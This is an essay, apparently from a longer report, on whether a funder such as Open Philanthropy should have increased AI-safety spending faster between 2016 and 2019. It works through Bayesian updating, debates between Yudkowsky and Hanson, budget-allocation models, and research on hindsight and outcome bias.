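Some increases in worry are both predictable and reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Most likely there will be no sign, and the passenger's estimate of the risk will rise to 10 percent. A funder who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably manageable can likewise expect to grow somewhat more concerned as it approaches. A passenger whose estimate jumped from 8 to 50 percent on seeing no sign would have started with the wrong numbers.

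The same rule gives critics reason to be cautious. It restricts what people may expect, but large surprises do sometimes happen, so one big revision doesn't prove bad reasoning. Carlsmith is more suspicious of people who think a disaster unlikely but grow more worried year after year.

### Would waiting have brought a clearer sign?

A funder whose estimate was 18 percent might still prefer to wait for better evidence. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that evidence good enough to settle the matter would never come in time. The essay appeared days before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero.

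Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and can leave without embarrassment. He thought that nothing short of a working AGI would let people react to AI in the same way.

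Yudkowsky supported this with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Both technologies did arrive, and people have said "50 years" about others and been right. Yudkowsky accepts that, but argues that the forecast feels the same to the person making it either way, because it mostly reflects that they do not yet see how to do it.

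His own experience at a conference is better evidence about AI in particular. After a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. One named a set of tests in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 to 60 percent right, and the panelist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90. Within months one had reached about 70, which was still consistent with the forecast. But people who could say so little about the next two years had no basis for confidence about the next 50 years.

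Yudkowsky's argument gives the critics only limited support. He thought AlphaGo showed that existing techniques would go further toward generality than he had expected. But he did not claim to know whether such a win reliably comes ten years before AGI, writing, "I don't actually know that. Neither do you." If nobody could tell which results were signs that AGI was near, a funder cannot be blamed for missing the importance of GPT-2, only for making plans that depended on recognizing such a sign.

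Grace (2021) doubts that people wait for alarms, even in real fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. People usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence and argument build up, while a few brave ones speak up early and risk embarrassment. Grace agrees that the fear of looking scared probably makes society too slow to respond. She suggests correcting for that bias at each stage. This suits a funder better than choosing between acting immediately and never acting, because a funder can raise a budget in steps.

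The economist Robin Hanson made the main case for waiting in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). He argued that law, competition and social norms already keep powerful organizations under control, and that society could mostly control rogue AI the same way when it appeared. He saw one main exception, the "foom" scenario, in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. He thought this unlikely, so he put a low value on early work.

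In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), recorded seven months after GPT-2, Hanson said that anyone who waits will know more and have more money. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field on nuclear war. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century. He agreed that if it came in a single jump with an average wait of 200 years, the half-percent chance each year would be worth acting on. But he thought progress usually comes in many small steps, so there would be time to notice. AlphaGo looked to him like a large step, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

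How good an idea waiting is depends on two numbers. Let k be how many times more good a dollar does after a clear warning than before it, and let s be the chance that the warning comes early enough to use the money. Waiting beats spending now if

s × k > 1.

If later money does three times as much good, the warning must have at least a one-in-three chance of coming in time to justify waiting. Hanson thought both the multiplier and the chance were high, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was close to zero. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this works only if there is ample time between the warning and the event.

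Hanson's later position suggests that s was lower than he supposed. In June 2022, two years after GPT-3, he still argued for delay in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, noting that a taxi firm would quickly replace a scheduling AI that stopped picking up passengers. He may yet be right that waiting is best. But GPT-3 had persuaded many people but not him, and Yudkowsky had predicted that any sign would leave some people unpersuaded. A funder who planned to wait until everyone agreed would probably have moved very late, when other donors were already funding the best projects.

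### From belief to budget

Doubling a probability need not double a budget, because the first million dollars in a field usually does more good than the tenth. In a common model, a budget of b spent on a cause of importance w does w × log b units of good, so an extra dollar does good in proportion to w/b. The funder does the most good when an extra dollar would do equal good in every cause, which means dividing its money among causes in proportion to their importance.

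If AI has a weight of 1 and all other causes together have a weight of 3, AI's share of the budget is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Doubling AI's weight raises its share to 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent. AI's budget therefore rises by 60 percent, and the budget for the other causes falls by 20 percent.

If AI's weight is proportional to the chance of transformative AI by 2036, the two results from Bayes' rule lead to very different budgets. The last column shows how much a funder loses by ignoring the evidence and staying at 25 percent. The loss is measured as the share of the budget that the funder could throw away and still do equally well by spending the rest perfectly.

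| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Best share for AI | Cost of staying at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | none |
| 18% | 38% | 4% of the budget |
| 43% | 59% | 23% of the budget |

So a funder that did not respond at all wasted almost a quarter of its money if the signals were independent, but lost little if they overlapped.

Two assumptions behind the table could easily be wrong. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of the budget, perhaps because a small field can absorb only so much, doubling AI's weight raises its share from 25 percent to only 32 percent. The weight also leaves out AI that arrives after 2036, although the funder cared about that too. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good if AI arrives by 2036 as it does otherwise. Raising the probability of AI by 2036 from 10 to 18 percent should then raise AI's share from 25 to 32 percent, and raising it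 to 43 percent should raise the share to 46 percent.

### What early money could buy

The tenfold advantage in that example is only a guess, and early money can also be worth less than late money. Ord explains in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see distant problems poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or something other researchers would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

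Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing a movement's direction does more good the sooner it happens. Early training gives people more years to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought early work of these kinds could plausibly be worth ten times as much as late work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

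Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on the median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey. If so, a funder should spend about a decade on direction, skills and growth before turning to technical research. A funder who in 2019 took seriously the risk arriving by 2036 had at most 17 years left, and should have started technical research sooner as well as spending more. So a change in timelines should change the mix of grants even if the total stays the same.

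Waiting to fund doctoral training can delay the supply of new researchers by years. A student who started a five-year program in 2016 would finish in 2021, while one who started after GPT-3 would finish in 2025 at the earliest. More money in 2020 could have paid for more students, but the only way to get more experienced researchers by 2021 would have been to hire them away from other work. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to the Berkeley center was an early investment in this kind of training.

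Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, because it helps to set direction. Such research is cheap compared with what it can influence. Suppose a funder pays $500,000 for a study of AI progress, and there is a 5 percent chance that the study leads it to move $50 million to grants that do half as much good again. The expected gain is

0.05 × $50 million × 0.5 = $1.25 million,

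or two and a half times the cost. The study would be a bargain even if it most likely changed nothing.

### If the alarm was false

If the funder had raised AI's share and the true weight had not changed, other causes would have lost money for no reason. In the budget model, moving to 38 percent when 25 percent was right costs about 4 percent of the budget, and moving to 59 percent costs 21 percent. Failing to move when the evidence was real costs almost the same, so a funder can't justify a big shift simply as a precaution.

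The losses would have fallen on work against pandemics and nuclear war, among other things. Covid-19 was a reminder that these risks were real, but it began to spread at the end of 2019, too late to inform that year's budget. Hanson thought people who think seriously about the future already gave AI far too much attention. He wanted them to divide their attention among many scenarios roughly in proportion to probability, with extra for those with extreme consequences.

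Hanson also worried that if many people warn loudly about AI long before it is dangerous, the public may learn to treat the warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they matter. This risk is real, but it comes mainly from publicity. A funder could have trained researchers or paid for measurements without telling the public that disaster was near.

Some of the spending would have kept its value even if the alarm had proved false. A person trained in machine learning or technology policy can work on other problems, whereas a paper about controlling one kind of system is worthless if nobody builds that system. Ord therefore prefers flexible resources while the future is unclear, and that preference should be stronger when a false alarm seems more likely. But if the whole concern turns out to be a fantasy, Carlsmith suspects that he and people like him will have been "actively foolish",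 even if they can call the decision reasonable for its time.

### A faster shift or the actual pace

The argument for moving faster relies most on who the funder was. Open Philanthropy had Amodei as an adviser and close contacts in Oxford, so it could have given the signals more weight than an outsider. By early 2019, deep learning was starting to overcome, in language, the problem Karnofsky had singled out in 2016, and he could have decided in advance how much weight to give such progress. The field was tiny, so early grants were worth the most, and larger grants later could not make up for the lost years of training. Waiting for agreement was a bad plan because agreement was unlikely. Together, these points could justify an estimate of 30 or 40 percent by the end of 2019 and giving roughly half the budget to AI.

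On the other side, the public signals overlapped, the compute trend was evidence in both directions, and even a perfect response to an estimate of 18 percent would have raised AI's budget by only about half. By the rough count of its main grants, Open Philanthropy's AI spending almost doubled between 2018 and 2019. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of few grants that were ready to recommend, and Shah recalls few "shovel-ready" chances in 2020 to fund work on persuading people that AI was near or dangerous. A shortage of people and projects would therefore probably have limited what more money could do. Ord's reasons for delay applied fully to technical research on systems that did not exist yet.

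The second argument is stronger on how much to spend, at least for a funder judged on public evidence. Its weakness is that it supports the amount Open Philanthropy spent, but outsiders can't inspect how that amount was chosen. Open Philanthropy published no estimate between 2016 and 2020 showing how AlphaGo Zero, the compute trend or GPT-2 had changed its view, so its spending may have been about right partly by luck.

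### Cheap steps on either view

A few inexpensive steps made sense whether the estimate was 10 percent or 43 percent. The simplest was to write down in 2016 which results would raise the estimate, by how much, and how likely each one was. This would have taken a few days. The funder could then have averaged the possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, to see whether 10 percent was too low.

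Another option was to pay one or two people to measure progress by tracking the compute used by each kind of system, its error at different sizes, and its scores on tasks chosen in advance. Skeptics had reason to want this too. Hanson asked for a record of how fast US jobs were being automated, and for examples of single innovations that had greatly changed a system's performance. An analyst could have collected both, and either could have moved the funder toward or away from AI. Someone doing this job in 2019 would probably also have noticed that language models were growing much faster than game-playing programs.

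Regular small commitments would have kept a funder reconsidering the question. Yudkowsky recalls that in MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He started advising students who meant to give later in life to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the recipient each time, so that they kept reconsidering. He suggested that people who intended to work on AI safety later spend two hours every six months on the best plan they could think of, then publish it. A foundation could have done much the same by revising its estimate and its AI budget on fixed dates and publishing a page of reasons each time.

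Finally, the funder could have paid for more doctoral students and early-career fellowships. At roughly $100,000 a year each, 20 more students would have cost $2 million a year, less than half of what the funder was already giving the Johns Hopkins center for its work on pandemics.

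## How do hindsight and known outcomes distort the verdict?

The cheap steps a funder could have taken in 2016 look obvious to anyone who has since used a chatbot, so verdicts reached today call for caution. Hindsight bias makes the rise of language models seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the outcome reveals nothing about how well the funder decided. A critic can correct for one bias and still show the other, for example by agreeing that nobody could have foreseen GPT-3 but still thinking less of a funder that had not prepared for it. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that the two effects were independent in *Looking back on the London Olympics*.

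### What knowing the result does to judgment

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they knew little about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account mentioned strengths and weaknesses on both sides. One group then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so the sentence was false for three of them.

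Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38 percent, up from 21 percent among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, and in all 24 comparisons the reported ending seemed more likely to the students who had read it. The average increase was 11 percentage points. As a likelihood ratio, the increase was about 2, and that ratio tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

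Doubling the odds is enough to matter here. Suppose a careful reader of the GPT-2 paper in 2019 would have given a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1/4, that language models would write working programs by 2023. Someone who knows it happened, and is as affected by hindsight as Fischhoff's students were, will think the same evidence supported odds of about 1/2, or 33 percent. A factor of 2 is also at the low end of the increase in odds that all the public evidence from 2016 to 2019 seems to justify. So hindsight alone could make that evidence look about twice as strong as it was.

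Some of the change in the students' answers may have been reasonable, because a person who learns who won a war also learns something about the two armies. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave the reported ending about 9 points more than students who had not been told. In a third experiment, 94 students who knew the ending guessed how students at other universities who did not know it had answered, and the error was again about 9 points. This third task is the closest to that of a critic of Open Philanthropy, who has to work out what somebody else could have seen.

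The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account from 1 to 7. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated it 5.8, those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1, and those who read no ending rated it 4.3. Readers of the GPT-2 paper also know what happened next. The paper contained a table in which larger models did steadily better, as well as summaries barely better than random sentences. The table now looks like the important part because GPT-3 followed. If the next model had disappointed, the same readers would probably point to the summaries.

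Hindsight also distorts memory. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were during President Nixon's coming visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. This is a good reason to trust Ord's curves from 2017 over anyone's memory of having expected scaling to work.

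### How well the finding has held up

Hindsight bias is real but modest in most studies. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. That would move a typical person who knows the result to about the 65th percentile of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for the almanac questions that many experiments use. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That equals about 0.35 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 2004 estimate.

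Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. A 2021 study of 890 people found an effect of 0.60, but the other two attempts failed. The more recent of these, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

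Fischhoff's ratio of 2 therefore can't be applied as a constant. Hindsight bias might inflate the apparent strength of the AI evidence by a fifth, or it might double it. Still, the bias seems to affect judgments of scientific results too. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff ran similar experiments in which people judged research results, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful repeat in 2021, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40.

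### The same precaution before and after a flood

Critics of a funder estimate probabilities, but they also judge whether somebody should have taken a precaution, and a legal experiment comes closer to that. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), 76 Stanford students watched a half-hour slide show about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or a loose boat might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year. American courts often call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

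Twenty-five students played a planning committee deciding whether to hire an operator for a new bridge, before any flood had happened. A weather expert told them that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, but never the height of the bridge. Six of them, or 24 percent, voted to hire the operator. The other 51 students played jurors in a lawsuit after a flood. They heard practically the same testimony, and 57 percent of them held the city responsible for not hiring an operator.

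The judge told all the jurors to use only what the city had known at the time. About half were also warned about hindsight and asked to think of ways events could have gone differently. The extra instructions made almost no difference, as 56 percent of these jurors blamed the city, compared with 58 percent of the rest. So a critic who begins by admitting that "this is easy to say in hindsight" has probably not corrected for hindsight bias.

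The experiment was small, and people are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a committee meeting. But the drawbridge case resembles the funder's problem quite closely, because both involve an expensive precaution, a probability near 10 percent and a judge who knows the outcome.

### Signals that led nowhere

Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, that signal is mixed in with many others. A funder watching AI in the 2010s saw several results and promises that looked at least as important as GPT-2 and then fell badly behind schedule.

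The most prominent failed predictions were about self-driving cars. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals, carrying paying passengers by 2021. Two months later Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted that the company had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but the service took several more years to spread to other large cities.

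In medicine, the big hope was IBM's Watson, but its public success with language led to very little. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM then tried to turn it into an adviser for doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson system for recommending cancer treatments and shelved it in 2016, before it got beyond pilot tests. IBM sold off much of its health business in 2022.

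The third example is OpenAI's Universe, released in December 2016. This software let an AI agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It came with more than a thousand games, websites and other programs, and OpenAI hoped that an agent with enough practice on these would learn to handle unfamiliar tasks quickly. Training was slow and unreliable, and by 2018 OpenAI had moved on. Useful agents of this kind arrived about eight years after Universe, and they were built on language models. A funder who had rightly picked out OpenAI at the end of 2016 and followed its plans would still have been watching the wrong project.

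None of these hopes was false forever, but the complaint against funders is about timing, and on timing all three signals were misleading. By the end of 2019 they were also evidence against early transformative AI. Suppose each disappointment had a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Together they would have reduced a joint ratio of 2 to

2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.5,

and a funder starting from 10 percent would have ended at 14 percent instead of 18. The 0.9 is a guess. The direction is not, and accounts that go straight from AlexNet to AlphaGo to GPT-2 leave it out. They make the same selection that people make when they remember only the forecasters who were right.

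### Good decisions with bad results

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good.

The first of those studies had only 20 participants, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded, and half read that it failed. They rated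 the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations for the physician and 0.8 for the patient, two or three times the typical effect in studies of hindsight bias. Yet the decision was the same in every case, and it was a good one given the numbers. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to people who survive the operation, a 55-year-old man can expect 13.8 more years with it (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it.

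Aiyer and colleagues did not include a group that was unaware of the result, so their study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. When asked whether the outcome should count, only 44 participants said it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so they would not have seen its effect on their ratings as a bias.

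Outcome bias affects how people judge Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. In December 2018, Musk thought OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant. If it had closed the following year, the grant would now be a little-remembered, failed attempt to gain some influence over a startup. Because OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, people treat the grant as either a great mistake or an act of foresight. Nothing that happened after March 2017 changed what the funder knew when it signed. Outcome bias can also make decisions look better than they were, so Berger's praise of the 2016 grants as prescient should be discounted as much as the criticism.

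### Best on the evidence and best on the facts

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "should". In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available to them from what they ought to do given all the facts, including those nobody could have known. The same decision can be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

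In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagines a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor has no way to tell which is which. Say that relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −10,000. Drug A is worth 80. Choosing B or C is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950.

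The doctor should obviously prescribe A, even though the doctor knows that one of the other drugs would be better because it would cure the patient. If a later test identifies B as the cure, a critic can truthfully say that B would have been better, but it would be absurd to say that the doctor should have prescribed it.

A funder that divides its budget among causes is in much the same position. In the simple budget model, AI gets 25 percent of the money when the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 10 percent, and 38 percent when the chance is 18 percent. It gets 77 percent if the funder is certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, and nothing if the funder is certain that it won't, because the model ignores AI that arrives later. So a funder that chose 38 percent could know in advance that its choice would look wrong in 2036. It would seem either to have spent half of what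 it should have on AI or to have wasted more than a third of its money.

Critics who say that more money for AI safety in 2016 would have done a lot of good may well be right, and that is useful to anyone deciding what to fund now. But to blame funders, critics must also claim that funders should have given more based on the evidence available in 2016, which doesn't include the later success of language models.

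### When the result is fair evidence

People outside a foundation, unlike the students in Baron and Hershey's study, don't have all the information the decision-maker had. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) is about when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. A result can be informative when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew or how careful they were. For example, a patient whose surgeon repaired the wrong knee has reason to suspect carelessness even without reading the surgeon's notes.

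Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that this argument was a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy, which reasons that bad decisions lead to bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. That reasoning doesn't prove the decision was bad, but the result can be a sound reason to think it more likely, provided that bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do.

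*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, gives an example with 100 good decisions and 100 bad ones. Three-quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad results, 75 therefore came from bad decisions. A judge who knows only that a decision turned out badly should raise the probability that it was a bad decision from 50 percent to 75 percent.

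The answer depends entirely on how closely results follow from the quality of decisions, and in forecasting a new technology the connection is loose. Suppose that 30 percent of careful funders would have recognized by 2019 where language models were heading, and 20 percent of careless ones would have, by luck or temperament. A failure to recognize it then has a probability of 70 percent for a careful funder and 80 percent for a careless one. Starting from 50 percent, the chance that a funder who missed it was careless rises only to

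0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53 percent.

Results can also help check what people say about their own decisions. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses a 1988 case in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if to reach for a weapon. A majority of the appeals court ruled that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, since the officer could not have known about it. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had really moved. They had a point, because an unarmed man is less likely to make a movement that looks like drawing a gun.

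Much of Open Philanthropy's reasoning is not public. The advisers' list of open problems from 2016 is unpublished, and so are any plans Karnofsky made for the possibility that only three or five years remained. Without these documents, outsiders can reasonably count the speed of AI progress a little against the funder. If it published them, outsiders could judge the reasoning directly and would learn almost nothing more from the outcome. The same applies to critics who say they expected this progress but wrote little down.

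### How much of the outcome is known?

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of transformative AI runs to 2036, so at the end of 2026 it has about ten years left. The December 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs was partly about a forecast whose outcome is still unknown.

Anyone who argued in 2018 that deep learning was about to stall was wrong. Larger language models kept getting better, and they now write, program and reason far better than anyone would have predicted from GPT-2's scores. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks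 every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is strong evidence that AI can do the hardest kinds of reasoning, but it does not settle whether AI will soon be transformative in the 2016 sense. Karnofsky's definition required a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and the proof alone is not one. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics also needs no laboratories, factories or clinical trials.

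Informed people still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. A few months earlier, Karnofsky had given transformative AI a more than 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2031. These forecasts concern different milestones. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the Riemann proof, so some members might now give earlier dates. But if the panel's medians are about right, Cotra's much-criticized median of 2050 was a good forecast.

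Even in 2036, the outcome will be weaker evidence than people expect of who judged well in 2016. If one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and another gave it 40 percent, its arrival would favor the second by a ratio of 4, and its absence would favor the first by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Neither ratio is enough to call the other forecaster foolish. A longtermist funder cares most about whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe and whether early research helped prevent one, and the answers may still be unknown after 2036.

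### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

The ex ante standard judges a funder by what it knew and what it could reasonably have found out at the time. Without the second part, warnings about hindsight could excuse almost any decision, and a foundation that never asked questions would be the hardest to fault. Lacking figures on compute, for example, is a weak excuse, because a funder could have had someone calculate them from published papers.

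The rule that the Stanford students applied to the drawbridge also applies to decisions about gathering information. A funder should pay for a study if the study costs less than the probability that it will change the funder's grants multiplied by the value of that change. By that rule, skipping a $500,000 study of AI progress with an expected gain of $1.25 million would be negligent, whatever the study would have found. Open Philanthropy did do some research, including 25 conversations with outside researchers, and it supported a large survey. It is harder to judge whether it studied the right things often enough after 2016.

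Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, which defenders of funders tend to forget. The difference between their committee and their jurors therefore does not show that the committee was right. Part of what looks like hindsight bias may be the correction of an earlier mistake. The smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cites, in which groups of students sat coughing and did nothing, supports the same point. The evidence available in 2017 may therefore not have supported what most people thought then.

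Fischhoff thought it unfair to blame people for inevitable occasional surprises unless the critics also try to improve the system. He agreed with Wohlstetter that plans have to work without certainty. If a funder defends itself by citing uncertainty, it is fair to ask how it planned for surprises.

### Fairer tests

The simplest way to reduce hindsight bias is to use only documents with dates on them. This removes false memories and later reinterpretation, but somebody still has to choose the documents, and a person who knows about GPT-3 will tend to pick the ones that mention scale. Choosing them by a rule fixed beforehand reduces that bias. For example, a reviewer could take every AI result that a particular newspaper or annual report covered between 2012 and 2019, and record what people expected to follow from it and what actually followed.

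Such a list would show how often results this promising led to something important, which critics need to know to judge whether a funder was too slow. Suppose that 20 results looked as promising at the time as GPT-2 did, and 2 of them led to something as important as GPT-3 within a few years. A policy of responding strongly to every such signal would have been wrong nine times out of ten. It might still have been worthwhile if the responses were cheap, but the critics would have to defend the policy with its 18 misses, not just the one success. If the list had only 4 results and the same 2 successes, they would have a much stronger case.

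An even better method is to use judges who do not know the result. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that one jury decides whether the precautions were adequate before anyone mentions the harm. This is nearly impossible for AI because almost every potential judge has heard of ChatGPT. But a researcher could show people the error curves, costs and expert opinions for a dozen unnamed technologies, some of which took off and some of which stalled, and ask them to divide a budget among the technologies. If most of them gave little to deep learning, the funder's pace would look reasonable. However, removing enough detail to keep the technologies from being recognized would also remove useful information, such as who was running the laboratories.

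Judges who know the result can at least write down specific reasons why it might have been different, such as a shortage of text or models that stopped improving at 10 billion parameters. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the earlier experiments that reduced hindsight bias required people to write down such reasons, while their own jurors only had to think about them. This takes little effort but probably won't help much, since Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

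A newer idea is to ask a language model trained only on text written before 2020. Unlike a person's answers, the model's could be free of hindsight, and a researcher could repeat the same question a thousand times. The model has to be trained this way from the start, because a current model told to answer as if it were 2019 would still be influenced by later events, much as Fischhoff's students could not ignore the ending of the war. GPT-3 nearly qualifies because its training text ended in October 2019, but OpenAI has withdrawn the original version, which would have been a poor judge of grants anyway.

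Knowledge of later events can leak into such a model, and this is hard to stop. A web page from 2018 may contain a paragraph that its owner added in 2023 without changing the date. The question can also reveal the answer, since nobody would ask in 2019 whether a company was about to build a language model 117 times larger than GPT-2 unless they knew that one had. People who choose among several versions of the model know what happened, and may prefer the version whose answers sound sensible to them. One check is to ask about events the model should not contain information about, such as the lockdowns of 2020. Another is to mix real developments with equally plausible ones that never occurred, and test whether the model can distinguish them better than forecasters of the time could.

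People who disagree now can avoid most of this trouble by recording their forecasts in advance. In 2021 Christiano put an 8 percent chance on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky put at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky by a modest ratio of about 2. Writing the numbers down took them a few minutes, and now nobody has to rely on memory to judge who was less surprised.
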